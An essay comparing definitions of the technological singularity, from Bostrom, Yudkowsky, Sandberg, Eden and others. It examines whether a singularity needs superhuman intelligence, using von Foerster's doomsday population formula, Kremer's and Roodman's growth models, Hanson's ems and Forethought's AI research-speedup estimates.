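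Bostrom's horizon for superhuman intelligence, the first third of the century, ends in 2033. He later put the probability at under 50 per cent, so a miss would not contradict that estimate. Moravec's claim about cheap hardware can be settled by 2030 without an agreed definition of intelligence.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 is close, and his prediction may be hard to judge. A computer could pass for a human in conversation without being able to do everything a human can do, so he could be right on one of his criteria and wrong on the other. He has kept the same year since 1999, which makes it possible for the prediction to fail. Platt complained that the horizon moves away as people approach it. This is true of Good, whose central guess moved from 1979 to 1994 in 11 years, but not of Vinge or Kurzweil, who did not change their dates as those years drew near.

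## How the main definitions treat the two elements

Vinge, Kurzweil and Walsh mean different things by "singularity", so they could agree on every fact about a superhuman machine and still disagree about whether the singularity had happened. Since 1998, several writers have tried to sort out these meanings. Many, but far from all, of the definitions they list or propose require superhuman intelligence, and hardly any require a near date.

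Since 1998 several writers have tried to sort out these meanings. Many, but far from all, of the definitions they list or propose require superhuman intelligence, and hardly any require a near date.

### Three claims that can come apart

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Bostrom distinguished at least three things that people meant by "the singularity", none of which includes a date. He called them Verticality (technological development becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (somebody creates a superhuman intelligence) and Unpredictability (beyond some point, we can foresee almost nothing).

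Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge's definition included them all. If the first two came true and the third did not, one person might say there had been no singularity, while another might say there had been one and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", but he wanted people to settle it so that they would not talk past one another.

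If unpredictability is part of the definition, then enough predictions like Bostrom's about the spread through space coming true would show that no singularity had occurred. Under a definition without unpredictability, they are just predictions about life after the singularity.

Bostrom's examples suggest that he cared most about superintelligence. He imagined a world without superintelligence but with mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule. Progress there would be very fast by today's standards, but he did not think there would be a singularity, because people would still face huge design problems. He thought there might still be a singularity in a world with superintelligence but no nanotechnology.

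Yudkowsky drew a similar division nine years later in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He gave each school a "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when technologies such as AI will arrive |
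| Event horizon | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence and make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what a superhuman mind will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to improve minds further | Each improvement leads on average to more than one other of similar size, until intelligence nears physical limits |

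Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is someone who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Nobody can describe 2099 if the strong event-horizon claim is true, and Moore's law stops applying once machines set the pace of research if the strong explosion claim is true.

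A forecaster can use a hardware trend to predict when the first superhuman machine will arrive without contradicting either claim, because people still do most of the research until then. Vinge's range is such a forecast. Kurzweil dates the singularity well after he expects human-level AI, so he has to reject the strong claims of both other schools.

Two of the three schools depend on superhuman intelligence. The only sign of a near date is the word "shortly" in the core claim of the event-horizon school, and that school's reasoning would be the same without it. The strong claim about accelerating change makes dates predictable but not necessarily near, since a smooth curve could put the first thinking machine in 2300.

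Yudkowsky says that Vinge coined the word "singularity" and that the event horizon is its original meaning. Ulam used the word earlier, so this is true only of the version with a superhuman mind.

Yudkowsky also offers a useful test, that a school of thought must have premises and a conclusion as well as a definition. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a futurist movement, had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky asks what would make that moment interesting apart from its definition. The same test applies to a near date, because expecting something to happen before 2050 gives no reason to think it will be important.

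### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. He credits Bostrom with first noticing the three main groups, which are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. By 2009, the word had also taken on other meanings. One is self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the development of still better tools. Another is a phase transition to a new form of organisation, in which artificial minds might succeed humanity or societies might merge into something larger. A third is a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection increases both rewards and instability until a crisis occurs.

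Only two of the nine meanings, the intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence, require a superhuman mind. The prediction horizon and the phase transition allow for one. None includes a date, although Sandberg notes elsewhere in the paper that futurists consider the singularity possible in the "mid-term future".

Sandberg thinks writers often conflate elements that would probably, but not necessarily, occur at the same time. In his "linear takeover" model, one of these elements, superhuman intelligence, arrives without another, acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

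As an invented example, suppose that all humans score between 95 and 105 on some scale, and that machines start at 20 and gain two points a year. Machines stay below every human for 37 years, then pass the most able human five years after reaching the least able one. People notice differences near their own level much more easily than differences far below it. An observer could therefore easily mistake this steady progress for an explosion, because the machines would seem to make no progress for decades and then leap ahead.

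Sandberg also distinguishes local singularities from global ones and fast ones from slow ones. A fast singularity might unfold on the timescale of computers and a slow one on the timescale of history. "Fast" and "slow" describe how quickly the transition happens, not when it arrives.

### Definitions built from components

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) include a near date in *Singularity Hypotheses*. They report that a growing number of scientists, philosophers and forecasters expect "an event or phase" before the middle of the 21st century that will radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature. That sentence does not mention superhuman intelligence, but they introduce it immediately afterwards by dividing singularity hypotheses into two scenarios. In one, software minds improve themselves until they far surpass people. In the other, people enhance their own minds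 and bodies until they become posthuman and overcome ageing, disease and death.

The book, which Eden, Moor and colleagues edited, has separate parts for the two scenarios. The introduction also sets out an "Argument from Acceleration", which begins with two premises:

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to think that it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.

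Advocates infer from these premises that a radical transformation is coming. Superhuman intelligence does not appear in the premises. The "several more decades" is how long the trend needs to last, which explains how a date can enter the description of the singularity even though nobody argues that the event must happen by then.

Amnon Eden returned to the definition four years later in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, where he proposes the formula "Singularity = Acceleration + Discontinuity + Superintelligence". He explains in a footnote that the 2012 definition left out superintelligence because it was implied. The formula adds superintelligence to acceleration and discontinuity, which were both already in Ulam's 1958 sentence. Eden quotes that sentence to explain what he means by discontinuity.

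Eden says his formula fits "all careful expositions" of a singularity that occurs by the mid-21st century. But he chose only accounts that include such a date, so their agreement cannot show whether a singularity needs one. Five of Sandberg's nine meanings do not include superintelligence, and Eden can defend the word "all" only by treating the people who use them as careless or as talking about something else.

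Discontinuity does separate some views. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects minds beyond ours, but thinks their emergence would be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier steps towards complexity. Under Eden's formula, he therefore rejects the singularity despite believing in superintelligence.

Thorstad takes a more flexible scheme from the 2012 volume, in which a singularity hypothesis is the claim that the growth of some quantity will accelerate and lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity could be economic output or computing power. Thorstad chooses the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents because that is perhaps the best-known version. The hypothesis he attacks therefore requires superhuman intelligence, though the scheme does not.

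His choice also rules out the posthuman scenario, because the growing intelligence must belong to machines. He sets no arrival date but expects the growth to be quick once it starts. At 2 per cent a year, he points out, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and few people would call that an explosion.

The futurist David Wood makes unpredictability a requirement. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* he defines the singularity as an unprecedented break in human history that begins when AIs become "comprehensively more intelligent than humans", lasts perhaps a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. He thinks we cannot predict when it will begin either, but that we must prepare for it without delay. He compares the situation to finding a terrorist's nuclear bomb triggered by radioactive decay, which it would be wrong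 to leave alone just because nobody could say when it would explode.

Kurzweil's 2005 definition, which Wood also quotes, contains neither of the added elements. Kurzweil calls the singularity a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". His wider account includes superhuman intelligence and the date of 2045.

### The definitions side by side

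In the table, "required" means that the element is part of the definition. "Usual" means that the writer mentions it as one possible form of the singularity, as a common feature, or only in a stronger version of the claim. "Absent" means that the definition does not include it. The entries for Yudkowsky's schools are based on their core claims.

| Definition | Acceleration | Superhuman intelligence | Near arrival date | Unpredictability |
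|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998: Verticality | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bostrom, 1998: Superintelligence | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Bostrom, 1998: Unpredictability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Yudkowsky, 2007: accelerating change | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Yudkowsky, 2007: event horizon | Absent | Required | Required ("shortly") | Usual |
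| Yudkowsky, 2007: intelligence explosion | Required | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Sandberg, 2009: accelerating change | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sandberg, 2009: self-improving technology | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sandberg, 2009: intelligence explosion | Required | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Sandberg, 2009: emergence of superintelligence | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent |
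| Sandberg, 2009: prediction horizon | Usual | Usual | Absent | Required |
| Sandberg, 2009: phase transition | Absent | Usual | Absent | Absent |
| Sandberg, 2009: complexity disaster | Usual | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sandberg, 2009: inflexion point | Required, up to that point | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sandberg, 2009: infinite progress | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Eden and colleagues, 2012 | Required | Required (implied) | Required | Absent |
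| Eden, 2016 | Required | Required | Usual | Usual |
| Thorstad, 2024 | Required | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Wood | Absent | Required | Absent | Required |

Nine of the 20 definitions require superhuman intelligence and two require a near date. These totals don't show how widely each requirement is accepted, because the lists overlap and Sandberg's nine meanings make up almost half the rows. The two "required" entries for a near date are also the least certain in the table, because one depends on a single adverb and the other comes from a sentence that reports what forecasters expect.

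### Why Bostrom dropped the word

Bostrom distinguished three meanings of "singularity" in 1998 but eventually abandoned the word. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explains that people had used it confusedly in many different senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more precise terms. He was interested in the possibility of an intelligence explosion, particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence.

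Bostrom also placed little weight on the argument from economic history, which is that growth might accelerate greatly again and that this is hard to imagine without faster and more efficient minds. He thought there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously. He didn't rely on a date either, because he observed that the expected arrival of intelligent machines had been receding by one year every year.

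He therefore kept only superhuman intelligence and the possible explosion from the ideas people had attached to the word. This seems a sensible choice for a book about what a superintelligence might do, because rejecting Kurzweil's curves or Vinge's dates gives a reader no reason to stop reading. It also drew attention away from the older, broader question of whether human affairs could change beyond recognition in some other way, which a book about superintelligence barely addresses.

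### The singularity in the present tense

Public use of the word "singularity" became looser while scholars were making their terms more precise. Singularity University has run courses on fast-improving technology since 2008. Wood says it uses the word to mean roughly the disruption of an industry by a new technology, as when digital cameras replaced film. Such a disruption requires neither a superhuman mind nor a transformation of human life.

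The heads of AI companies have changed the idea in a different way, by describing the singularity as near or already under way. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that we were near the singularity, though it was unclear on which side. In his June essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that we were past the event horizon and close to building digital superintelligence. He kept superhuman intelligence and moved the date up to the present, but gave up most of the idea of a sudden break. In his account the singularity happens gradually, along a smooth curve that looks vertical only to people looking ahead.

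In July 2026 he went further and said "we are now in the singularity". He again denied that there was a single decisive tipping point and called the change "one crazy exponential". This description includes only accelerating change and a date, without a finite-time singularity or a discontinuity.

Other company heads and founders have kept the date too:

- Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also claimed in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived.
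- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that it had begun that year.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

The habit has spread beyond AI companies. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, announced in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity as of 1 January.

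Whether such statements are true depends largely on the definition. If the singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, it has not happened yet. If it is a period of very rapid change, as in Kurzweil's definition, it may have begun, but people will probably know when it began only in retrospect. The claim that it has "begun" is also harder to disprove than Vinge's prediction, which named 2030. It does not specify what should happen by when, so it is consistent with almost any pace of progress over the next few years.

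These speakers run or helped found companies that benefit when investors and customers believe AI is transforming the world. This is a reason to ask for evidence, and the measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are better evidence than the announcements.

### What usage can and cannot settle

The comparison shows fairly clearly that superhuman intelligence has become the standard defining element among people who study AI, though a substantial older usage does without it. A near date is usually a forecast about the singularity rather than part of its definition. It fits more naturally in the definition of a singularitarian, someone who thinks that a singularity is likely soon and that people should act to make it go well. A person who changes their expected date from 2045 to 2400 can stop being a singularitarian without changing their mind about what a singularity is.

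We can't learn what a singularity requires from how people use the word. If Eden's formula is correct as a definition, then "there can be no singularity without superintelligence" is true only by definition, like "there can be no widow without a marriage." That leaves open whether some other cause could accelerate technology until human affairs could not continue as we know them. Finding such a cause would not refute Eden, who could decline to call the result a singularity.

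A better test of necessity is to remove an element and see what is left. The 2012 description still describes the same upheaval without the phrase "before the middle of the 21st century". Eden's formula without superintelligence reduces to acceleration and discontinuity, which is still a coherent idea and roughly the one Ulam described. The event-horizon argument, however, needs superhuman minds, because without them it gives no reason to expect anything strange.

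## Could there be a singularity without superhuman intelligence?

Superhuman intelligence is easy to remove from a definition of the singularity, but it is harder to describe a world without it and to say whether anything there would deserve the name. Possible examples include models of long-run growth, in which ordinary people do all the thinking and growth still speeds up towards a date, and imagined futures in which technology advances rapidly although no single mind is better than the best human one.

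### A population heading for infinity

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a world population of about 5 million 10,000 years ago and about 200 million in the year 1. That is one doubling every 1,500 years. The population then doubled roughly four times by 1960, once every 500 years on average.

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, thought he had found the formula behind this acceleration. In November 1960 he, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They argued that the human growth rate rises with the number of people, because people can talk to each other and form coalitions against nature, and a bigger population makes a stronger coalition. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space.

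If the growth rate is proportional to the population, N, then the number of people added each year is proportional to N². This is the hyperbolic case with exponent 2 from the first section. Von Foerster and his colleagues let the data choose the exponent, and it came out at 2.01. Their fit to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

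where t is the date in years. The power of 0.99 is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. The population therefore doubles each time half the remaining years have gone.

They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was never a serious prediction. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But extending the formula backwards puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

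The table compares the formula with the actual population. The 1960 figure is a World Bank total from Trading Economics' *World Population*. The later figures are from the United Nations, and most are reproduced in *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024) and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
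|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 1.5% |
| Mid-1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 1.9% |
| Mid-1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 2.7% |
| Mid-1995 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 3.2% |
| Mid-2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 3.8% |
| 1 January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Yet even with 205 billion people, the world's land would on average be only a little more crowded than Bangladesh is now. It would reach one person per square metre about eleven hours before the end. Nearly all of the disaster happens on the last day. This is typical of hyperbolic growth, and it makes a hyperbolic forecast easy to believe beforehand.

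The predicted day passed without incident, as UA.News reported in *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The report wrongly calls the model exponential, since an exponential curve would not have given a date.

### When the trend broke

The formula did well for decades. *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (Nautilus, 2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that hyperbolic growth beat the projections of professional demographers in the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low.

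SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the forecast's failure to around 1993, when the population began to fall behind it. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes that the population was still ahead of the forecast at the halfway point, which he gives as 1994. The difference is trivial, because with the printed formula and UN figures, the population falls below the forecast at about New Year 1994.

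But the trend had broken much earlier. Hyperbolic growth requires a rising growth rate, and the actual rate peaked in 1963. Our World in Data puts the peak at 2.3 per cent, while the World Bank series in FRED's *Population Growth for World* gives 2.1 per cent for that year. From about the mid-1970s, the population grew more slowly than the formula required. It stayed above the formula's figure for almost two more decades only because it was 12 per cent ahead by 1975.

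The answer to when the curve failed depends heavily on how it is fitted. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moves the date at which the curve reaches infinity to about 2040 and finds no clear departure from it yet. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) moves that date to 2037 and finds a departure starting around 1950. Yakovenko gets 2030, and thinks the population followed the hyperbola only from about 1700 and left it after 2000. The growth rate is a better guide than any of these fits, because it must rise on every hyperbola, whatever the date.

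The reasons for the break are fairly well understood. *World Population Growth Rates* attributes the rise in growth up to the early 1960s to lower mortality, and the fall afterwards to later marriage and the spread of effective contraception. Demographers call this the demographic transition, in which death rates fall before birth rates do and the population grows fast in between. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted their law to history when the gap between birth and death rates was at its widest.

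They had also proposed a remedy, a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. SciTechDaily reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. In most places, families made the decision themselves, without a peoplo-stat.

Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a rounded peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This forecast already looks too low, because Statistics Times puts the population at 8.30 billion in mid-2026 and expects it to pass 10 billion in the 2050s. A curve's close fit to the past seems to be weak evidence about the future unless there is a mechanism behind it that will continue to work.

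Still, von Foerster's 1960 model shows that a singularity without superhuman intelligence is conceivable. Human affairs as we know them could not continue if the population doubled every few months, even if nobody had superhuman intelligence. But the model includes no mechanism by which the population could grow that fast.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a better mechanism in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. It has three links:

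1. Each person has about the same small chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists. So twice as many people produce twice as many ideas.
2. Better technology produces more food.
3. In a poor society, more food means that more children survive. So the population grows until people are about as poor as before, and the larger population has still more ideas.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. He found that the annual growth rate had been roughly half a percentage point higher for every extra billion people. If this rule had held after 1960, the population would have become infinite in the mid-2020s, close to von Foerster's date.

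Kremer's more interesting test compares five regions that rising seas separated when the ice sheets melted: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. When Europeans arrived thousands of years later, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer's model predicts this order, but these are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size, for example in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

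His full model does not end in a singularity. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children as their incomes rise, so the third link fails and new wealth no longer produces more inventors. The other two links can still hold, and rich countries still invent things. The blogger Scott Alexander called his essay on von Foerster's model *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, and the SSC Podcast (2019) released a recording of it.

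In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled the world's economic output instead of its population, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, people invest part of what they produce in the factors that increase production, including labour, capital and technology. Because all of these can grow together, output grows faster as it gets larger. Roodman also added random shocks, so the model gives a range of futures instead of a single curve. In the middle of that range, output becomes infinite in 2047.

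Roodman did not think output would become infinite, but he took the result as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable. When he included the depletion of natural resources in the model, the economy could collapse as well as explode. Growth was faster in the industrial era than the model predicts and slower in the last few decades, as one would expect if greater wealth no longer led to more people and, through them, more ideas. Roodman thought AI was the most plausible way back to explosive growth.

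### A sequence of sudden changes

Robin Hanson thinks the long-run record looks more like a few separate periods of steady growth than one smooth hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three such periods to two million years of estimated world output. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is approaching a doubling every 6.3 years under industry.

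The move to farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and the move to industry made it about another 140 times faster. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson thought the data weakly suggested that such a change might come within the next century. The evidence is weak because the pattern has only two examples.

Growth within each period is exponential, so this model never reaches infinity, but that would hardly matter to anyone living through the change. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would grow 67-million-fold in a year, and something would certainly run short before then. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that some kind of friction always turns up. Friction can stop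 a quantity from becoming infinite but still allow an enormous change first.

Hanson's earlier transitions, to farming and to industry, matter more here than his forecast because human minds brought about both. In a later essay he called them singularities too. A hunter's way of life could not continue among farmers, and most people in industrial countries no longer do what nearly everyone did in 1700. Naudé (2026) goes further, arguing in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that the Industrial Revolution, which he dates from about 1700, heralded a terminal phase of human existence.

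Farming and industry, however, spread over many generations, so people were born into a slightly different world from their parents and got used to it. Ulam doesn't say in his sentence how quickly human affairs must stop being what they were, but "some essential singularity" suggests something more abrupt than two centuries of factory building. The past transitions therefore show that ordinary minds can end a way of life, but not that they can do it fast enough for anyone to experience it as a break.

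### Machines that can build anything

In the 1990s, the obvious candidate for a future technology that might provide that speed was mature nanotechnology. Bostrom thought it would not bring a singularity by itself, because people would still have to do the designing. For example, a machine that can build any aircraft in an hour is little help to someone who doesn't know how to design a better one. Bostrom also guessed that it would take several years before nanotechnology was used to make most things.

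He seems right about the bottleneck. Cheap manufacturing removes the wait for parts and prototypes, and engineers who could test ten versions of an engine in a morning would learn much faster. But someone still has to think of the ten versions and understand why nine of them failed. Cheap manufacturing without superhuman intelligence would be close to the future Vinge called a glut of technical riches.

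Bostrom's verdict is less convincing on whether human affairs could go on. If every town could make nearly anything from cheap raw materials, most trade and factory work would disappear, and every town could also make weapons. In the same 1998 discussion, the novelist David Brin worried that the means of mass destruction were spreading to small groups and even individuals, and he thought people would be doomed unless they became much wiser. A war fought with weapons made this way could end human affairs as we know them without any further progress.

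This case does not count as a singularity under Bostrom's own Verticality, which requires extremely fast development, but it could under the 1958 wording. Poverty, war or extinction could meet that wording as easily as remarkable advances could.

A singularity that began without superhuman intelligence would also be unlikely to remain without it for long. Bostrom expected molecular manufacturing and superhuman intelligence each to lead to the other fairly soon. With molecular manufacturing, people could make computers far more powerful than a brain, then scan brains and run them on those computers, or use artificial evolution to search for an intelligent program. He allowed that the software might be very hard to develop, in which case scanned brains could come first.

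*The Future of Humanity* gives a more general reason, the Technological Completion Conjecture. If people never effectively stop developing science and technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Superhuman intelligence, if possible, would presumably be one such capability. A civilisation that kept accelerating without superhuman intelligence would then eventually develop it, unless the civilisation stopped on purpose.

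The conjecture also implies that a superhuman mind is not needed for any of the other capabilities, because ordinary people would eventually get them all. Such a mind would only make them come sooner and put someone else in charge of them. As Bostrom says, the conjecture may be false, because some possible technology could be too hard to develop however long people tried. But anyone who thinks that superhuman minds are necessary for the great change, and not just for its speed, has to say which technologies people could never develop without them.

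### Copies of ordinary people

Hanson's best-known scenario ends the shortage of designers without making any of them smarter. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines that people learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program before anyone knows how to write an intelligent program from scratch. Such a program, which he calls an em (short for emulation), wants to be paid for its work and has the person's memories, skills and bad habits.

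Ems differ from other people in two ways. Anyone with a spare computer can copy an em, including its training, in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a child. An em also runs faster on faster hardware. Hanson supposes that a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as we do, so it would live through eleven months while one of us slept for eight hours.

Employers would mostly copy the best workers, and Hanson expects the great majority of ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people. These ems would be very able by present standards, but none would be much more intelligent than the person it was scanned from. He thinks the economy might double every month or so. The age might last only a year or two in ordinary time, although the ems would experience a thousand years or more.

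Kremer's loop broke because rich people have fewer children. The em economy restores it because a rich company can buy more computers and run more ems, who produce more ideas and wealth. The speed of this loop depends on how quickly people and ems can build hardware rather than on how quickly children grow up.

Human affairs as we know them would not continue in Hanson's scenario. He imagines ordinary humans living comfortably at a distance from the em cities, on pensions and investments. He thinks the ems might leave human property alone because they would rely on the same laws. Even if he is right, nobody in a human body would earn a wage or decide much of importance. If a government took three months to debate a law, the ems it governed would live another 250 years in the meantime.

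Even if ems count as human, their lives would not be human affairs *as we know them*, which is Ulam's qualifier. An em could make a hundred copies of itself for an afternoon's work and then delete most of them, and nobody has lived that way. One might still argue that human affairs would simply have moved to the ems, and this has some force if ems are conscious and keep human loves and quarrels.

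The scenario may never happen. Nobody has scanned a human brain and run the copy on a computer, and programmers have already built AI systems that do expert work without copying a brain. Ems are still useful as a test because they change the speed and quantity of thought but not its quality.

### A century in a decade

The research group Forethought makes a similar argument about AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. AI cannot yet fully replace human researchers, so the two efforts cannot simply be added together. Once it can, they argue, total research effort will grow at closer to AI's rate, and a century of technological progress could fit into a decade or less.

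The argument is about quantity, since it requires AI that can stand in for a good human researcher and enough chips to run very many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to go well beyond human ability, but the argument can be considered without that expectation.

Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results, so a thousand times as many will not make progress a thousand times as fast. If speed rises with the square root of their number, a thousandfold increase makes progress about 32 times faster. If speed rises only with the power of 0.3, progress is about eight times faster, and a century of progress would take about 13 years. These exponents are invented, but even strongly diminishing returns could leave a speedup near Forethought's figure. Slow experiments and chip shortages could reduce the speedup further.

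In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also at Forethought, studied the narrower question of how much AI that automates AI research would speed up AI progress. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years' worth would. Although they take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, their estimates are much more modest than the word "explosion" suggests.

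MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century in a decade by asking readers to imagine that everything since 1925 had happened ten times as fast. The Soviet Union would have tested its first atomic bomb five months after the first American test instead of four years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, with the same few men making the decisions.

Humans can understand every invention on this list, since humans made them all. The danger comes from institutions that still work at their old pace. A four-year electoral term would cover forty years of technical change, and rules that took a regulator five years to write would be half a century out of date. In 1955, von Neumann made almost exactly this complaint about tools outgrowing the human pace.

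This case is the closest to the 1958 remark, but it is less certain than the em case to end human affairs as we know them. People could use AI advisers to speed up their institutions, or delay the use of some inventions until they had rules for them. Some industries would also change slowly whatever researchers discovered, because buildings and power stations take years to replace. Even a century's worth of discoveries would therefore take time to change how people live.

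### Is a fast crowd a superhuman mind?

Vinge would probably say that these cases still involve superhuman intelligence. Ems that think a thousand times as fast as people are examples of what he called weak superhumanity. His list of routes to superhuman intelligence also included a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, so he did not require a superhuman entity to be a single brain.

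He could add that the minds would not stay ordinary. A thousand years of research by able people would probably produce ways to improve a mind, and the ems would have strong reasons to use them. Vinge also doubted that a merely fast mind was stable, and wrote in 1993 that it would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time. Hanson avoids this by having old ems retire and fresh copies of younger ones replace them.

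Bostrom first excluded groups from superintelligence and later included them, at least in principle. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and are bad at much that a person does easily, such as holding a real-time conversation. *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Collective superintelligence, the form that could include such groups, is a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any current cognitive system. Quality superintelligence is a mind much cleverer than ours.

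His earlier reason does not work against fast crowds in any case. A committee of ems running at a thousand times human speed could discuss a question around the clock for what felt to them like a week, and answer ten minutes after someone asked. To the person asking, they would seem like a single being that knew far more than any expert and had thought the matter through.

A large number of minds is less impressive by itself. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had strong young players to advise them. A crowd that votes is no more insightful than its best members and sometimes overrules them. Groups do better in science because people can check a proof or repeat an experiment, and so everyone can adopt one person's good idea. A fast crowd would be most clearly superhuman in such fields, and perhaps not much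 better than we are at judging a novel or choosing a leader.

A more serious reply to Vinge is that superhuman intelligence is very old if a crowd counts as superhuman whenever it outthinks every individual. Organised groups routinely design and build airliners, which no person could do alone. Von Foerster and his colleagues had already described a humanity so closely linked that one could treat it as "a single person playing a two-person game with nature". By that standard, the superhuman mind existed throughout the period their data cover, from the time of Christ onwards, so it cannot be what distinguishes the coming change from past ones.

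Defenders of Vinge could set the threshold higher and count a crowd as a superhuman mind only if it far outperforms all of present humanity. That would exclude airliner factories and include the ems. But the claim that a century of progress in a decade requires a superhuman mind would then be nearly empty, because anyone who brought about such progress would by definition have far outperformed present humanity.

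The claim is stronger if superhuman means *better* and not just faster or more numerous, because it then implies that no quantity of human-level thinking could bring about the change. Nobody has given much of an argument for that, and the em and Forethought cases count against it. Vinge's example of a dog that would gain no human insight however long it lived shows that some minds have limits that more time can't overcome. It does not show that our limits would keep us from developing nanotechnology or making another century of progress in physics, and the past four centuries of science are some evidence that they would not.

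Vinge's arguments from speed and displacement apply to fast crowds of human-level minds, which would accelerate progress and could easily displace us. His argument from prediction still depends on the quality of intelligence, and it largely doesn't apply to ems, because they would want money, status and company, and we could guess a good deal about how they would behave. Their inventions would be as hard to foresee as those of the next thousand years are now, but that is the ordinary difficulty of predicting the distant future, over a shorter period.

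### The wording of 1958 and Vinge's

Whether a singularity needs superhuman intelligence therefore depends on which wording is used and, for Vinge's, on which kind of superhuman mind he means. The table shows whether each case would count as a singularity, assuming it happened as described and no better minds followed.

| Case | Could human affairs as we know them continue? | Singularity for Vinge, if fast minds count | Singularity for Vinge, if only better minds count |
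|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's population | No | No | No |
| Mature nanotechnology | Perhaps not | No | No |
| Ems at a thousand times human speed | No | Yes | No |
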